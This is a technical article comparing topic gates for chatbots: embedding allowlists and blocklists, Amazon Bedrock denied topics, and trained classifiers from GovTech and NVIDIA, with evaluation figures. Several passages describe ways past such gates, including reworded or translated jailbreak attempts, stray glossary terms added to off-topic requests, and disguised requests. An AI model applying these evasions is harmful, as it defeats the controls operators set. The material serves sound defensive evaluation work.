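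| bge-m3 | 0.61 | 100% | 67% | 40% | 27% | 13% | 49% |

The final column pools the five kinds of attempt, which API7 reports separately. Every model caught every near paraphrase, but they caught only between 13% and 73% of attempts that pursued the same goal in unrelated words. The choice of embedding model made a large difference. gemini-embedding-001 gave unrelated messages the highest scores but also separated the groups best. A high noise floor is therefore no reason to reject a model, provided the company sets the threshold for that model.

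Against an English list, three of the five models scored attempts much lower in Chinese than in English. The median for text-embedding-3-large fell from 0.487 in English to 0.378 in Chinese, below the model's 0.43 threshold. The median for qwen3-embedding-8b fell from 0.664 to 0.557, below its threshold of 0.63, and the one for text-embedding-3-small fell from 0.448 to 0.362. The other two barely changed: gemini-embedding-001 went from 0.731 to 0.705, and bge-m3 rose from 0.600 to 0.609. With Chinese examples, each model's Chinese median was either above its English one or within 0.024 of it. Low scores in Chinese make a blocklist miss attempts, but they make an allowlist turn away Chinese-speaking customers, so a shop should store examples in every language its customers use.

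Each percentage for a single kind of attempt rests on only 15 messages, so one message moves it by almost seven points. API7 also set each threshold on the same ordinary messages it used to count false refusals, so new traffic could produce more false refusals. Still, API7 sells products built around this gateway and has little reason to publish unflattering numbers. It concludes that semantic screening "should not be the only control for an important policy", and recommends adding keyword rules and a dedicated moderation service.

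Alanova, Minko and colleagues (2026) independently found a similar pattern on a larger scale in *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks*. They applied the nearest-example rule as a blocklist, with 13,811 English examples of jailbreaks and other unsafe prompts. They tested it in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, allowing at most 1% false alarms. With bge-m3, the blocklist caught 79% to 92% of attempts in a collection that mostly followed familiar templates, but only 3% to 6% in the most varied collection.

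Alanova and colleagues also tested the effect of a longer list. Using all of the examples instead of a quarter of them raised the share of English attempts caught from 95% to 98% and the false alarm rate from 63% to 80%. The threshold was evidently far too loose for practical use. Both rates rose because the formula takes the maximum similarity, which extra examples can raise but never lower. On an allowlist, extra examples would reduce false refusals and increase false admissions.

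### From a blocklist to an allowlist

API7's catch rates don't directly measure how often people would get past an allowlist, because they come from tests of blocklists. A message can evade a blocklist with almost any wording that is unlike a few forbidden examples. An allowlist requires the message to be close to a permitted example, so it would usually refuse the unrelated wording that so often got past the blocklists.

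That is an advantage against outsiders, but honest customers also use wording unlike the examples. Someone who writes "it split down the side the first time I wore it" wants a refund and may use none of the words in the refund example. When a message expresses a listed idea in words far from the examples, a blocklist wrongly admits it and an allowlist wrongly refuses it.

The 13% to 73% range isn't an estimate of how many such customers an allowlist would let through, because an allowlist can use a lower threshold (0.3 in API7's support example, against 0.47 for its blocklist with the same embedding model). The order probably still holds, with near paraphrases of an example least likely to be refused and the risk rising as a customer's wording moves further from it.

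The overlap between related messages and real attempts probably also carries over to an allowlist, where the equivalent problem is an out-of-scope request on a neighbouring subject. A shop that handles deliveries may not want its assistant to advise on customs law, but a question about import duty on a parcel could easily score higher than a vague complaint about a late order. No threshold would then block the question and allow the complaint.

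API7's test does not cover users who deliberately move towards the permitted examples, for instance by adding a few words from the permitted subject. Rzepka, Muraji and Obayashi, in *Evaluating Lightweight Embedding Guardrails for Cost-Effective Misalignment Mitigation* (2026), tried this on a Japanese assistant for questions about export controls. They averaged the embeddings of 86 in-scope questions and refused any message whose cosine similarity to the average was too low. Then they took off-topic questions and put between one and five random terms from an export-control glossary in front of each. The results for 336 off-topic questions were:

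| Embedding model | Refused with one added term | Refused with five added terms |
|---|---|---|
| multilingual-e5-large-instruct | 55% | 9% |
| sentence-bert-base-ja-en | 78% | 20% |
| bge-m3 | 71% | 29% |
| bert-base-japanese | 71% | 58% |
| bge-multilingual-gemma2 | 99% | 100% |

For three of the five models, adding five stray terms was enough to get most off-topic questions through, though the requests were unchanged and the terms didn't form a sentence. A plausible cover story, like the one the employee in NVIDIA's apple-pie tutorial used on the general model, might work even better.

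The result for bge-multilingual-gemma2 is hard to judge because Rzepka and colleagues report no rate of false refusals, and a gate that refused every message would also score 100% on this test. They suggest that the extra terms pushed messages away from the tight centre of the permitted questions. If so, the gate might also refuse a real question containing several technical terms. The model's embeddings were still vulnerable to added terms when the researchers trained a simple classifier on them instead of measuring the distance to the average. Refusals fell from 98% with one added term to 51% with five.

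Their English test also has no in-scope questions, so it can't show whether an English-speaking researcher would get an answer. They translated 34 off-topic questions into English, and the Japanese gate refused between 79% and 100% of them, depending on the embedding model. One of the models that reached 100% had been trained only on Japanese, so it may have given all English text low similarity scores, whatever the topic.

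Unlike this gate, AISIX compares each message with the nearest example rather than an average. This should let through more legitimate questions that are far from the centre of the permitted topics, but it may also let through disguised requests, which need to resemble only one permitted question. Neither API7 nor Rzepka and colleagues tested how added terms affect an AISIX allowlist.

### Same subject, different request

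The added terms work because embeddings capture a text's subject better than what its author wants. In *Topic Is Not Agenda*, Yoo (2026) measured a similar gap on 1.6 million scientific papers. Yoo used citations to group the papers into broad sub-fields and, within those, into narrower research questions, then found each paper's ten nearest neighbours by cosine similarity. Across four embedding models, 45% to 52% of the neighbours came from the same sub-field, but only 15% to 21% shared the research question. API7's test also included two of these models, gemini-embedding-001 and qwen3-embedding-8b.

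Papers are longer than chat messages, and Yoo's narrow groups are very narrow, so a shop should not expect the same percentages. It faces a similar difficulty, though, because "Where is my parcel?" and "Write a Python script that tracks my parcel" share a subject, and the shop wants to answer only the first. Embeddings may work well enough if the shop's scope is a broad subject, such as anything to do with parcels, but they work less well when the scope depends on what the customer wants done.

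Kulkarni and colleagues found a related result with short queries. They took pairs that all-MiniLM-L6-v2 had matched at a threshold of 0.55 and had a language model judge whether a correct answer to one query would also correctly and completely answer the other. The judge agreed for only 2.1% to 3.9% of the sampled pairs across two datasets, one of chatbot conversations and one of Quora questions. A topic gate doesn't need to pass such a strict test, since two questions about deliveries can both be in scope and require different answers. But the result means that a match at that threshold is poor evidence that two people are asking for the same thing.

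*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) showed that cosine similarity can give arbitrary results for learned embeddings, although Parupudi notes that the argument concerned certain linear models. Parupudi's own experiments suggest that a shop would gain little by replacing cosine similarity. None of 19 simple measures beat it by a useful margin on embedding models that spread their texts evenly. These included most of the models in the study that were trained to compare texts. On models that crowd their texts together, a measure based on the rank order of the numbers in each embedding did better, but its correlation with human labels was only about 0.05 higher.

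## Amazon Bedrock's denied topics: a blocklist for comparison

AISIX compares each message with stored examples, while Amazon's gate is a blocklist that uses a written description of each subject to refuse. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out general models from many developers through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* describes six kinds of filter that a company can put around these models. Five deal with harmful content, particular words, personal data, answers that stray from their source documents, and answers that break a set of logical rules. The sixth is *denied topics*, subjects the company doesn't want its assistant to discuss.

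### Writing a denied topic

In AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content*, the example is a bank that wants its assistant to stay away from investment advice and cryptocurrencies. For each topic, the bank writes a name and a definition of up to 200 characters. It can add up to five sample phrases of up to 100 characters each. One topic might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Investment Advice",
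  "definition": "Recommendations to buy, sell or hold shares, bonds, funds, gold or other investments.",
  "examples": ["Should I invest in gold?"],
  "type": "DENY",
  "inputEnabled": true,
  "inputAction": "BLOCK",
  "outputEnabled": true,
  "outputAction": "BLOCK"
}
```

A guardrail, AWS's name for a set of filters, holds at most 30 topics. Bedrock checks both the customer's prompt and the model's reply against every topic and returns a message the bank wrote in advance if it finds a match. The bank can switch off either check, and it can set the action to "NONE" to report matches without blocking them, as monitor mode does in AISIX.

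These settings include no threshold. If the gate refuses too much, the bank has to reword the definition or change the sample phrases. AWS's sample definition of investment advice, for example, covers questions as well as recommendations and includes managing money to earn a return. "Which of your savings accounts pays the most?" arguably fits that description, but a bank would want to answer it, so the definition above is narrower.

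AWS advises that a definition should describe a subject precisely and should not contain an instruction such as "block everything about cryptocurrency". It also advises against using a topic to catch the name of a person or a competitor, since Bedrock has separate filters for words and personal data.

### Why the feature can't serve as an allowlist

AWS also tells users not to define a topic by what it leaves out. Its examples of definitions that "must not be used" include "All contents except medical information".

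That rule prevents a company from turning the blocklist into an allowlist. A bank's allowlist refuses everything except banking, so a blocklist with the single topic "everything except banking" would make the same decisions. The settings offer no other way to create an allowlist, because AWS's *GuardrailTopicConfig* lists "DENY" as the only valid topic type.

AWS doesn't explain the rule, but a likely reason is that the filter checks whether a text belongs to a theme, and "everything except banking" has no theme. It covers subjects as unrelated as limericks, rashes and Python scripts. AWS's instructions don't suggest that Bedrock would reject such a definition, but a bank that used one would depend on behaviour that AWS warns against.

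The bank could try to cover everything else with 30 broad but ordinary topics, much as libraries sort all knowledge into about ten main classes. However, a topic as broad as "economics and law" would also block much of the bank's own business, and the bank couldn't write an exception to allow it. Topics defined by subject also miss requests that are about banking but out of scope because of what the customer wants done, such as writing a poem about an overdraft or a script that adds up card payments.

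AWS has changed denied topics since 2025 without removing this limit. *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics* (2025) introduced a Standard tier that handles typing errors better and supports up to 60 languages. The older Classic tier supports English, French and Spanish. In November 2025 AWS improved how the Standard tier handles code, and it now also checks comments and variable names for denied topics. *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* gives a maximum of 1,000 characters for Standard definitions, but AWS's main instructions and technical reference still give 200, so a developer who needs a long definition should test one first.

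A longer definition can describe a subject better, but the company still has to name the subject. AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide* records no allowlist feature between August 2025 and August 2026. In June 2026 AWS released an API that runs individual checks and returns a score from 0 to 1, leaving the developer to set the threshold. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces a new API targeting agentic AI workflows* (2026) lists checks only for harmful content, prompt attacks and personal data, not for topics, where a score would have given companies finer control.

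### Six requests to a bank's assistant

Suppose a bank's assistant handles accounts, cards and payments. One version has a blocklist of 30 topics, including investment advice, and the other has an allowlist with examples of ordinary questions about those three subjects. The decisions in the table are invented to illustrate how each design would typically behave.

| Request | Kind of request | 30-topic blocklist | Allowlist |
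|---|---|---|---|
| "What's the daily limit on my card?" | Plain, in scope | Admits | Admits |
| "My husband died last week. What do you need from me?" | Unusual, in scope | Admits | Refuses (wrong) |
| "Should I invest in gold?" | Forbidden topic on the blocklist | Refuses | Refuses |
| "Write a limerick about cheese." | Harmless, not on the blocklist | Admits (wrong) | Refuses |
| "How can I read my ex's messages without her knowing?" | Harmful, not on the blocklist | Admits (wrong) | Refuses |
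| "To complete my account form, I need to know whether to move my savings into gold." | Disguised | Refuses | Admits (wrong) |

The bereaved customer has a good reason to contact the bank, but their message doesn't mention an account, card or payment. The bank should add an example about bereavement, but it would then also have to think of customers who have changed their name, are moving abroad, or have a flatmate who keeps opening their post.

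The limerick costs the bank a fraction of a penny and might cause some embarrassment. The question about the ex-partner's messages is more serious, and the blocklist lets it through because nobody at the bank thought to list stalking. Bedrock's separate misconduct filter might still block the request, or the general model might refuse it, but neither of these protections is part of the topic gate.

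The disguised request has the least certain outcome in the table. The blocklist has a fair chance of catching it because it still plainly mentions gold, but API7's blocklists missed many reworded attempts, and a vaguer message might get past Bedrock too. The allowlist may admit the request because it mentions an account, a form and savings. This kind of disguise helps a user only against an allowlist, because someone who wants a limerick from the assistant with the blocklist can just ask for one.

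### What nobody listed

Each design makes errors that better detection can't remove. Let u be the share of in-scope requests that fall under none of the permitted topics, and let a be the share of the remaining in-scope requests that the gate refuses by mistake. If the allowlist refuses everything unlisted, its rate of false refusals is

u + (1 − u) × a.

If only 1% of a specialized shop's legitimate requests are unlisted and the gate wrongly refuses 2% of the others, it refuses 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 3%, of all legitimate requests. A bank gets more varied questions, so 6% of its legitimate requests might be unlisted. With an equally accurate gate, the bank's refusal rate would be 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.02, or about 7.9%. Even a gate that recognized every listed topic would refuse 6% of the bank's legitimate requests.

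Suppose a share v of out-of-scope requests are on topics missing from the blocklist, and the gate misses a share m of the rest. The rate of false admissions is then v + (1 − v) × m. If the 30 listed topics cover 70% of out-of-scope requests and the gate misses a tenth of those, the rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 37%. Perfect detection of the listed topics would lower it only to 30%.

In 1,000 messages, 900 of them in scope, the allowlist would wrongly refuse about 71 customers, and the blocklist would wrongly admit 37 stray requests. Which is worse depends mostly on what the 37 requests are. If they are harmless, such as requests for limericks, the bank should probably prefer the blocklist. If one of them could lead to a fine or bad press, it may prefer the allowlist. The blocklist also wrongly refuses some legitimate questions, but mainly those close to a denied topic, such as the one about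 savings accounts, and most customers never ask such questions.

A blocklist therefore suits a company that can list the subjects its assistant must avoid. A bank, for example, may want to keep its assistant off a few regulated subjects and not much mind what else it discusses. NVIDIA's apple-pie tutorial worked this way, with seven forbidden subjects. An allowlist suits a company whose assistant has a small, repetitive job but could go wrong in many ways, most of which the company hasn't thought of.

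Chua and colleagues at Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech) object to blocklists because "enumerating all off-topic or unsafe prompts manually is not feasible". A denied topic works better than a list of prompts because one definition can cover any number of wordings. But there is also no end to the subjects that might need blocking, and Bedrock allows at most 30 denied topics.

Chua and colleagues also criticize curated examples and blacklists, including AWS's, for high rates of false positives. Their experiments give this criticism less support. They did not test Bedrock, and the closest gate they tested stored three on-topic and three off-topic examples and classified each new prompt by its nearest neighbours. It caught only 63% of off-topic prompts, but 94% of the prompts it flagged were off-topic. Half the test prompts were on-topic, so it wrongly flagged about 4% of those.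 Its main fault was missing off-topic prompts, as we would expect from the argument about enumeration.

One reply to GovTech is that nobody can list all of a broad assistant's permitted topics either. A general office assistant might have to deal with spreadsheets, travel, tax forms, leaving cards and much else, so an allowlist would be unworkable, while a blocklist of five or six subjects might be enough. Chua and colleagues nearly concede this when they note that "off-topic" loses much of its meaning if the system prompt invites users to chat about anything. They avoid both lists by training a classifier to compare each request with the system prompt.

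I would put the bank somewhere in the middle.

A bank can easily list its everyday questions and its regulated subjects, and it may want to use both lists. Neither list covers the bereaved customer or the question about the ex-partner's messages.

### Using both lists

Bedrock can't combine the two, but several gateways can. Kong's *AI Semantic Prompt Guard Policy* describes the usual rule for a gateway that compares embeddings. It blocks any request that matches the deny list, even if the request also matches the allow list. A request that misses the deny list must still match the allow list to get through. The four possible outcomes are:

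| | Matches the allow list | Misses the allow list |
|---|---|---|
| **Matches the deny list** | Refuse | Refuse |
| **Misses the deny list** | Admit | Refuse |

The combination admits only requests that both lists would admit, so it can't have more false admissions than the better of the two. But it also refuses any legitimate request that either list would refuse. If the bank's allowlist refuses 7.9% of legitimate requests and its blocklist refuses 1%, the combination refuses between 7.9% and 8.9%, depending on how much the two groups overlap. In the earlier table, it would get every request right except the bereaved customer's, which still matches nothing on the allowlist.

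The blocklist can be much shorter once an allowlist is in place. It no longer needs entries for limericks or stalking, because the allowlist already refuses them. The bank can reserve the blocklist for subjects close to its permitted ones, such as investments, tax and cryptocurrency, where an allowlist is weakest. WSO2's *Semantic Prompt Guardrail* gives a similar example, in which the allowlist admits requests for summaries and the deny list contains only phrases that people use to make a model ignore its rules.

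API7 says the deny list should win because a permitted example may happen to be close to a forbidden one, and it should not let a forbidden request through. This means that if the savings question matches "investment advice", the bank can't unblock it by adding it to the allowlist and has to change the deny list instead.

If a match on the allowlist overrode the deny list instead, the bank could unblock the savings question by adding one example to the allowlist. But the request about gold and the account form would also get through if it resembled a permitted question, so the deny list would no longer stop forbidden requests disguised as permitted ones. If the gateway also admitted messages that matched neither list, as a blocklist with exceptions would, the limerick would get through again too.

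The deny list takes precedence regardless of which list the software checks first, because a message has to pass both checks. Apache APISIX's *ai-prompt-guard*, a plugin for an open-source gateway that matches text patterns instead of embeddings, checks the allow list first, while AISIX checks the deny list first. The order can affect only details such as which error message the user gets.

Thresholds matter more. WSO2 applies one threshold to both lists, so raising it makes the deny list more lenient and the allowlist stricter. API7 lets a company set a threshold for each list and recommends calibrating them separately. Its support allowlist uses 0.3, and would refuse three of the four legitimate sample requests if it used the deny list's 0.47. If the deny list used 0.3, it would probably refuse many more ordinary messages on related subjects.

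Combining the lists also helps with prompts in other languages, which Kong warns can get past a deny list. These prompts will often score too low for the allowlist as well, so the gateway will refuse them, along with legitimate questions in any language for which the bank has stored no examples.

A bank that already uses Bedrock can get much the same result by putting an embedding allowlist in front of it. AWS lets companies apply its guardrails to models hosted anywhere, so the two gates can run in sequence, and a request has to pass both. Bedrock also checks replies. If a customer disguises a question about gold well enough to pass both input checks, an answer that recommends buying gold still matches the denied topic, and Bedrock can block it before the customer sees it.

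## Trained classifiers from Singapore's GovTech and NVIDIA

Chua and colleagues at GovTech replaced both kinds of list with the system prompt, which the company has already written. Their classifier estimates the probability that the user's prompt U is off topic for the system prompt S, and the gate refuses U if that probability exceeds a threshold.

The system prompt therefore serves as the allowlist. The online shop's prompt limits the assistant to orders and returns, so the classifier should recognize "The zip broke after two days" as a return, even though nobody has stored an example about zips. If the shop starts selling gift cards, it can add them to the prompt without retraining the classifier.

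A description may also cover legitimate requests that nobody thought to list. For example, a classifier could learn that a death in the family is a common reason to contact a bank.

### Training without customers

A classifier learns from labelled examples, and a company that hasn't launched its assistant has no customer messages to label. Chua and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write the examples. They first defined "off-topic" and listed awkward cases, such as very short prompts, prompts in several languages and attempts to get around the scope. GPT-4o then wrote system prompts for many imaginary products, along with on-topic and off-topic user prompts for each. Random seed words and varied sampling settings kept the output from being repetitive. GPT-4o produced more than 2 million pairs of system and user prompts, and the experiments used only a small part of them.

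The variety of products matters because a request for Python code is off topic for a health-policy assistant and on topic for a programming tutor. A classifier trained on both has to learn how a request relates to the assistant's scope, since memorizing that Python is forbidden would give the wrong answer for the tutor.

Because GPT-4o wrote both the requests and, in effect, the labels, the classifier may learn patterns in GPT-4o's writing that are unrelated to topic. Real customers may also go off topic in ways that the generated requests don't cover. Chua and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend retraining on real messages once the assistant is in use.

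### Encoding the two texts separately or together

Chua and colleagues trained two versions of the classifier. The *bi-encoder* processes the system prompt and the user prompt separately with a small embedding model of 33 million parameters. Added layers then relate the two results, condense each into a single list of numbers, and pass both lists to a final layer that gives the probability. Unlike cosine similarity, which compares two separate embeddings with a fixed formula, the bi-encoder learns how to compare them.

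The *cross-encoder* processes the two texts together, so it can relate the word "script" in "Write a Python script that tracks my parcel" to "orders and returns" in the system prompt as it reads them. This should help when a request shares a subject with the scope but asks for something else. Chua and colleagues consider the cross-encoder generally more accurate on short texts, while the bi-encoder can take longer system prompts and needs slightly less compute.

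Both versions took about 0.03 seconds per check on an NVIDIA T4 graphics card, compared with about three seconds for the refusal in NVIDIA's apple-pie tutorial. Neither version reads the earlier conversation, so a follow-up like "And for children?" is as ambiguous as it is with an embedding allowlist.

### Results on 17,201 pairs

Chua and colleagues tested the classifiers and several alternatives on 17,201 pairs written by GPT-4o. The last column follows from the precision and recall, assuming that half of the pairs were on topic:

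| Method | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Approximate false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-encoder, trained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1% |
| Bi-encoder, trained | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1% |
| Same cross-encoder before this training | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.93 | 82% |
| Cosine similarity | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 1% |
| GPT-4o mini, asked to classify | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 5% |
| GPT-4o, told to refuse off-topic requests | – | 0.94 | 0.97 | 6% |

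Training made most of the difference. Before training, the cross-encoder scored how similar two texts were in meaning, and it flagged almost everything as off-topic at the threshold used. Even an on-topic question is rarely similar in meaning to a system prompt, because a question asks for something and a system prompt gives instructions.

GPT-4o, when told to refuse off-topic requests, caught 97% of them, only two percentage points fewer than the cross-encoder. The cross-encoder's larger gain was in false refusals, which fell from about 6% to 1%. GPT-4o mini matched the cross-encoder's recall without further training. These are 2024 models, and a current small model might well do better, so a company should try one before training its own classifier.

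The trained classifiers did slightly worse when a different language model generated the test data. On 29,635 pairs from Llama 3.1 405B, the cross-encoder's recall fell from 0.99 to 0.94, so its misses rose from about 1% to 6%. The bi-encoder's recall fell from 0.95 to 0.90.

### How a good ranking can miss most off-topic prompts

A small invented example shows how cosine similarity can rank prompts fairly well and still miss more than half of the off-topic ones. Suppose ten user prompts have these similarities to a system prompt:

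- on topic: 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.50;
- off topic: 0.62, 0.58, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.40.

When each off-topic prompt is paired with each on-topic prompt, the off-topic one has the lower similarity in 22 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.88. If the gate flags everything below 0.48, it catches two of the five off-topic prompts (40% recall) and refuses no on-topic prompts. Raising the threshold to 0.64 catches all five but also refuses one of the five on-topic prompts, which has a similarity of 0.50.

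Chua and colleagues describe their cosine threshold as heuristic. It was evidently cautious, since it blocked only about 1% of on-topic prompts. A higher threshold would have caught more than 42% of off-topic prompts, but it would also have blocked more on-topic ones.

No threshold would have let a score with an AUROC of 0.89 match the cross-encoder, though. A gate that catches 99% of off-topic prompts while refusing 1% of on-topic ones must have an AUROC of at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 0.98. This is because its ROC curve reaches a recall of 0.99 at a false-positive rate of 0.01 and can't fall after that.

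Developers still use plain cosine similarity. The railway assistant built by Russo and colleagues averages the similarity between an engineer's question and the passages it retrieves from the specifications, and rejects the question if the average is below 0.3. It also compares the answer with the passages, with a threshold of 0.5. Passages about the subject of a question are probably a better reference than a system prompt, so GovTech's 42% figure may not apply to this gate.

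### From a balanced test to real traffic

Take the cross-encoder's results at face value, with 99% recall and 1% false refusals, and suppose that 5% of a shop's messages are off topic. Of every 10,000 messages:

- 500 are off topic, and the gate flags 495 of them;
- 9,500 are on topic, and the gate flags 95 of them.

The share of flags that are right is

495 / (495 + 95) = 495 / 590 ≈ 0.84.

Precision was 99% in the balanced test, but in the shop about one in six refusals goes to a customer with a legitimate request.

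Small differences in the false-refusal rate have a large effect on precision. GPT-4o mini had the same recall as the cross-encoder but refused about 5% of on-topic prompts. In the shop with 5% off-topic traffic, it would make roughly one false refusal for every correct one. Rounding in the cross-encoder's reported rate also matters, since a true rate of 0.5% would give a precision of 91% and a rate of 1.5% would give 78%.

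Choosing a threshold is easier with the cross-encoder than with cosine similarity because its scores are well calibrated on GovTech's synthetic test, where about 80% of prompts that scored 0.8 were off-topic. But half the prompts in that test were off-topic. If only 5% of the prompts a shop's chatbot received were off-topic, a smaller share of those scoring 0.8 would be. GovTech has used the classifier internally since September 2024, typically with thresholds between 0.4 and 0.6.

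### Harmful prompts paired with random scopes

Chua and colleagues also report that their classifiers catch harmful prompts and jailbreaks. They took prompts from four existing collections and paired each with a random system prompt from their synthetic data. The recall was:

| Collection | Bi-encoder | Cross-encoder |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 99% | 83% |
| TrustLLM | 97% | 78% |
| Singapore-specific harmful prompts | 86% | 74% |
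| JailbreakBench | 82% | 68% |

The random pairing makes this a weak test of whether the gate detects harm. If a user asks a tax assistant for bomb-making instructions, a classifier can flag the request as unrelated to tax without recognizing any danger. A request for ways to hide income from the tax office is both harmful and on topic. Random pairing would rarely produce such a request, and the experiment did not include harmful requests rewritten to fit the scope. A company that wants to block harmful requests within its own subject still needs a separate filter.

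JailbreakBench also contains harmless prompts. If these also had random system prompts, most were as off topic as the harmful ones, and a gate that judged only the topic should have flagged both. Yet 84% of the prompts the bi-encoder flagged were harmful. The bi-encoder may have learned to react to harmful wording as well as to topic, perhaps because GPT-4o's off-topic examples included such wording.

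The results are more useful as a test of off-topic detection on prompts that GPT-4o did not write for this purpose. Nearly all the harmful prompts must have been outside their random scopes, so a perfect topic gate would have flagged almost all of them. The cross-encoder caught 99% of GPT-4o's off-topic prompts but missed between 17% and 32% of the harmful prompts. The bi-encoder did worse than the cross-encoder on the synthetic test but better on all four collections. A team choosing between them on the synthetic scores alone would probably have picked the cross-encoder, which does worse on unfamiliar text.

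### NVIDIA's dialogues with distractors

NVIDIA's training data includes whole conversations. In *CantTalkAboutThis*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and colleagues (2024) used a language model to generate 60 scenarios in each of nine domains, such as banking, health and travel. For each of the 540 scenarios, the model wrote a detailed system prompt and two conversations that followed it, for a total of 1,080 conversations.

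The model then wrote five *distractors* for each dialogue, user messages meant to pull the conversation off course, and chose where to insert each one. For example, after a bot confirms a flight, the user might ask how to get a pilot's license. The correct reply to a distractor was a fixed refusal. Sreedhar and colleagues made one version of the data with GPT-4 Turbo and another with Mixtral, an open model whose output NVIDIA could use commercially.

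The original purpose was to train a general model to stay on topic by itself, without a gate. To test this, Sreedhar and colleagues kept banking out of the training data. They also asked two experts in dialogue systems to write 100 new distractors for 20 of the banking conversations. Here is the share of distractors that each model refused:

| Model | Written by GPT-4 Turbo | Written by experts |
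|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 74.0% | 52.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.6% | 38.3% |
| Mixtral-Instruct | 47.3% | 5.0% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on the GPT-4 version | 99.2% | 74.7% |
| NVIDIA 43B, trained on the Mixtral version | 99.8% | 94.9% |

Every model did worse on the human-written distractors. The model trained on the GPT-4 version went from missing fewer than one in a hundred to missing one in four. The model trained on the Mixtral version did better on them but refused 3.3% of on-topic messages, compared with 0.5% for the GPT-4 one. At that rate, the shop with 5% off-topic traffic would have about 314 false refusals for every 475 correct ones.

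Sreedhar and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to how smoothly people change the subject. After a bot confirms a flight to Miami, a request for a good book is easy to recognize as off topic. A question about the best beaches near Miami follows naturally from the booking but is still outside the bot's job. The experts' distractors had higher cosine similarity to the preceding message than GPT-4 Turbo's, which fits this explanation.

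About 67% of the synthetic distractors went outside the permitted subjects, compared with 33% of the human ones. Half of the human distractors instead broke rules about the order or tone of the conversation. Part of the drop therefore reflects how well the models enforced those other rules, and a shop that only wants to keep its assistant to orders and returns might see a smaller drop.

The scoring may also have underrated the untrained models. Sreedhar and colleagues searched the replies for phrases such as "I am sorry" or "related to the scenario". The system prompt had told the models to use a fixed refusal, but a model that politely steered the user back in other words could still be counted as having answered the distractor.

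All these models are now old, and 100 distractors from one domain is a small test. Still, the gap between the columns is a reason to distrust a gate's score when a language model wrote the off-topic messages, as with GovTech's 99%.

### The topic-control model

NVIDIA later used the Mixtral version of the data to train a gate. According to the model's documentation, *Llama-3.1-NemoGuard-8B-Topic-Control*, NVIDIA started from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It used LoRA, which leaves the original model's weights unchanged and learns a small set of additional ones, to train the model to label a user's message instead of replying to it.

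The model takes a system prompt and the conversation so far, ending with the message to check, and returns "on-topic" or "off-topic". The developer has to end the system prompt with a fixed instruction to answer with one of those two labels, and NeMo Guardrails can then run the model as an input check. Unlike GovTech's classifier, it has the context needed to interpret "And for children?" because it reads the whole conversation. However, as with Bedrock's denied topics, the shop has no threshold to adjust.

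The wording of the prompt determines whether the gate works as an allowlist or a blocklist. If the prompt assigns a role, such as banking assistant, the model treats anything outside that role as off topic by default. The developer can also forbid subjects within the role, such as cryptocurrency. But in NVIDIA's sample conversation, the prompt only requires a polite tone and rules out travel and tourist destinations. The model correctly flags a question about Barcelona's most popular beach, but nothing in that prompt makes a request for a limerick off topic.

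The model can also enforce distinctions that embeddings handle poorly. In an example from *Llama 3.1 NemoGuard 8B Topic Control*, NVIDIA's page for the packaged version, a company's investor-relations bot may discuss the company's finances but may not make predictions. When a user asks the bot to speculate about how a recession could affect the business, the model returns "off-topic", even though the subject is permitted. An embedding allowlist with examples about the company's finances might well have let that question through.

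NVIDIA names F1 and accuracy as its metrics and describes a test on the 100 human-written distractors, but the model's documentation contains no results. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is high only if both are. The closest published figures are for an earlier 8B model that Sreedhar and colleagues trained from Llama 3 on the Mixtral data. It refused 81% of the human-written distractors and 0.5% of the on-topic messages, with an F1 of 0.885. The later model produces labels instead of replies, so its scores could be noticeably higher or lower.

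The documentation is also inconsistent about what the test measures. It describes banking as a domain the model never saw in training, but elsewhere lists it among the nine training domains. NVIDIA says its results suggest strong performance in other domains, but still recommends thorough testing outside those nine, which don't cover online shops.

NVIDIA has since marked the packaged version as no longer supported, but its NeMo Guardrails tutorials still recommend the model for restricting topics. A company starting now should check what NVIDIA supports before building on the model.

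### Newer guard models

NVIDIA's later models combine topic control with safety moderation. In *Safety Through Reasoning*, Sreedhar, Rebedea and Parisien (2025) trained guard models to explain a verdict before giving it, and tested whether adding the CantTalkAboutThis dialogues to the training data helped the models apply a company's own rules. They used two benchmarks, one of which includes bans on financial and tax advice, much like Bedrock's denied topics. Adding the dialogues raised average F1 across the two benchmarks from 0.871 to 0.893 for a model trained on one safety dataset, and from 0.861 to 0.872 for a model trained on another.

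The explanations slow the gate down. A check took 0.019 seconds on average without an explanation, 35% longer with a one-sentence explanation and 171% longer with a full one. The one-sentence explanations were nearly as good as full ones on standard safety tests but less accurate on custom rules, which topic gates depend on.

NVIDIA released a model of this kind in November 2025. *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview* reports an F1 of 0.868 on custom policies when the model generates an explanation and 0.857 when it does not. In one example, a user thanks a computer-support bot for help with a printer, then asks which stocks to buy. The expected label is "harmful", because the model uses its safety labels for off-topic messages too. The bot's instructions forbid investment advice, so the example doesn't show how the model handles off-topic subjects that the instructions don't mention.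 In June 2026 NVIDIA added the custom-policy feature to a newer model, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026).

The benchmarks behind these F1 scores also cover ordinary safety rules and attempts to override instructions, so none of the scores shows how often a model misses off-topic messages. The 2025 and 2026 results therefore don't replace the test on human-written distractors, even though the models are newer.

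Recent evidence from a related task suggests that specialized training can still reduce false alarms. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail that detects policy violations. The guardrail wrongly flagged 1 of 238 harmless questions about compliance, while a model without the specialized training wrongly flagged 85 because it tended to react to sensitive words even in innocent questions. A bank's topic gate could make the same mistake with a customer who asks how to report fraud.

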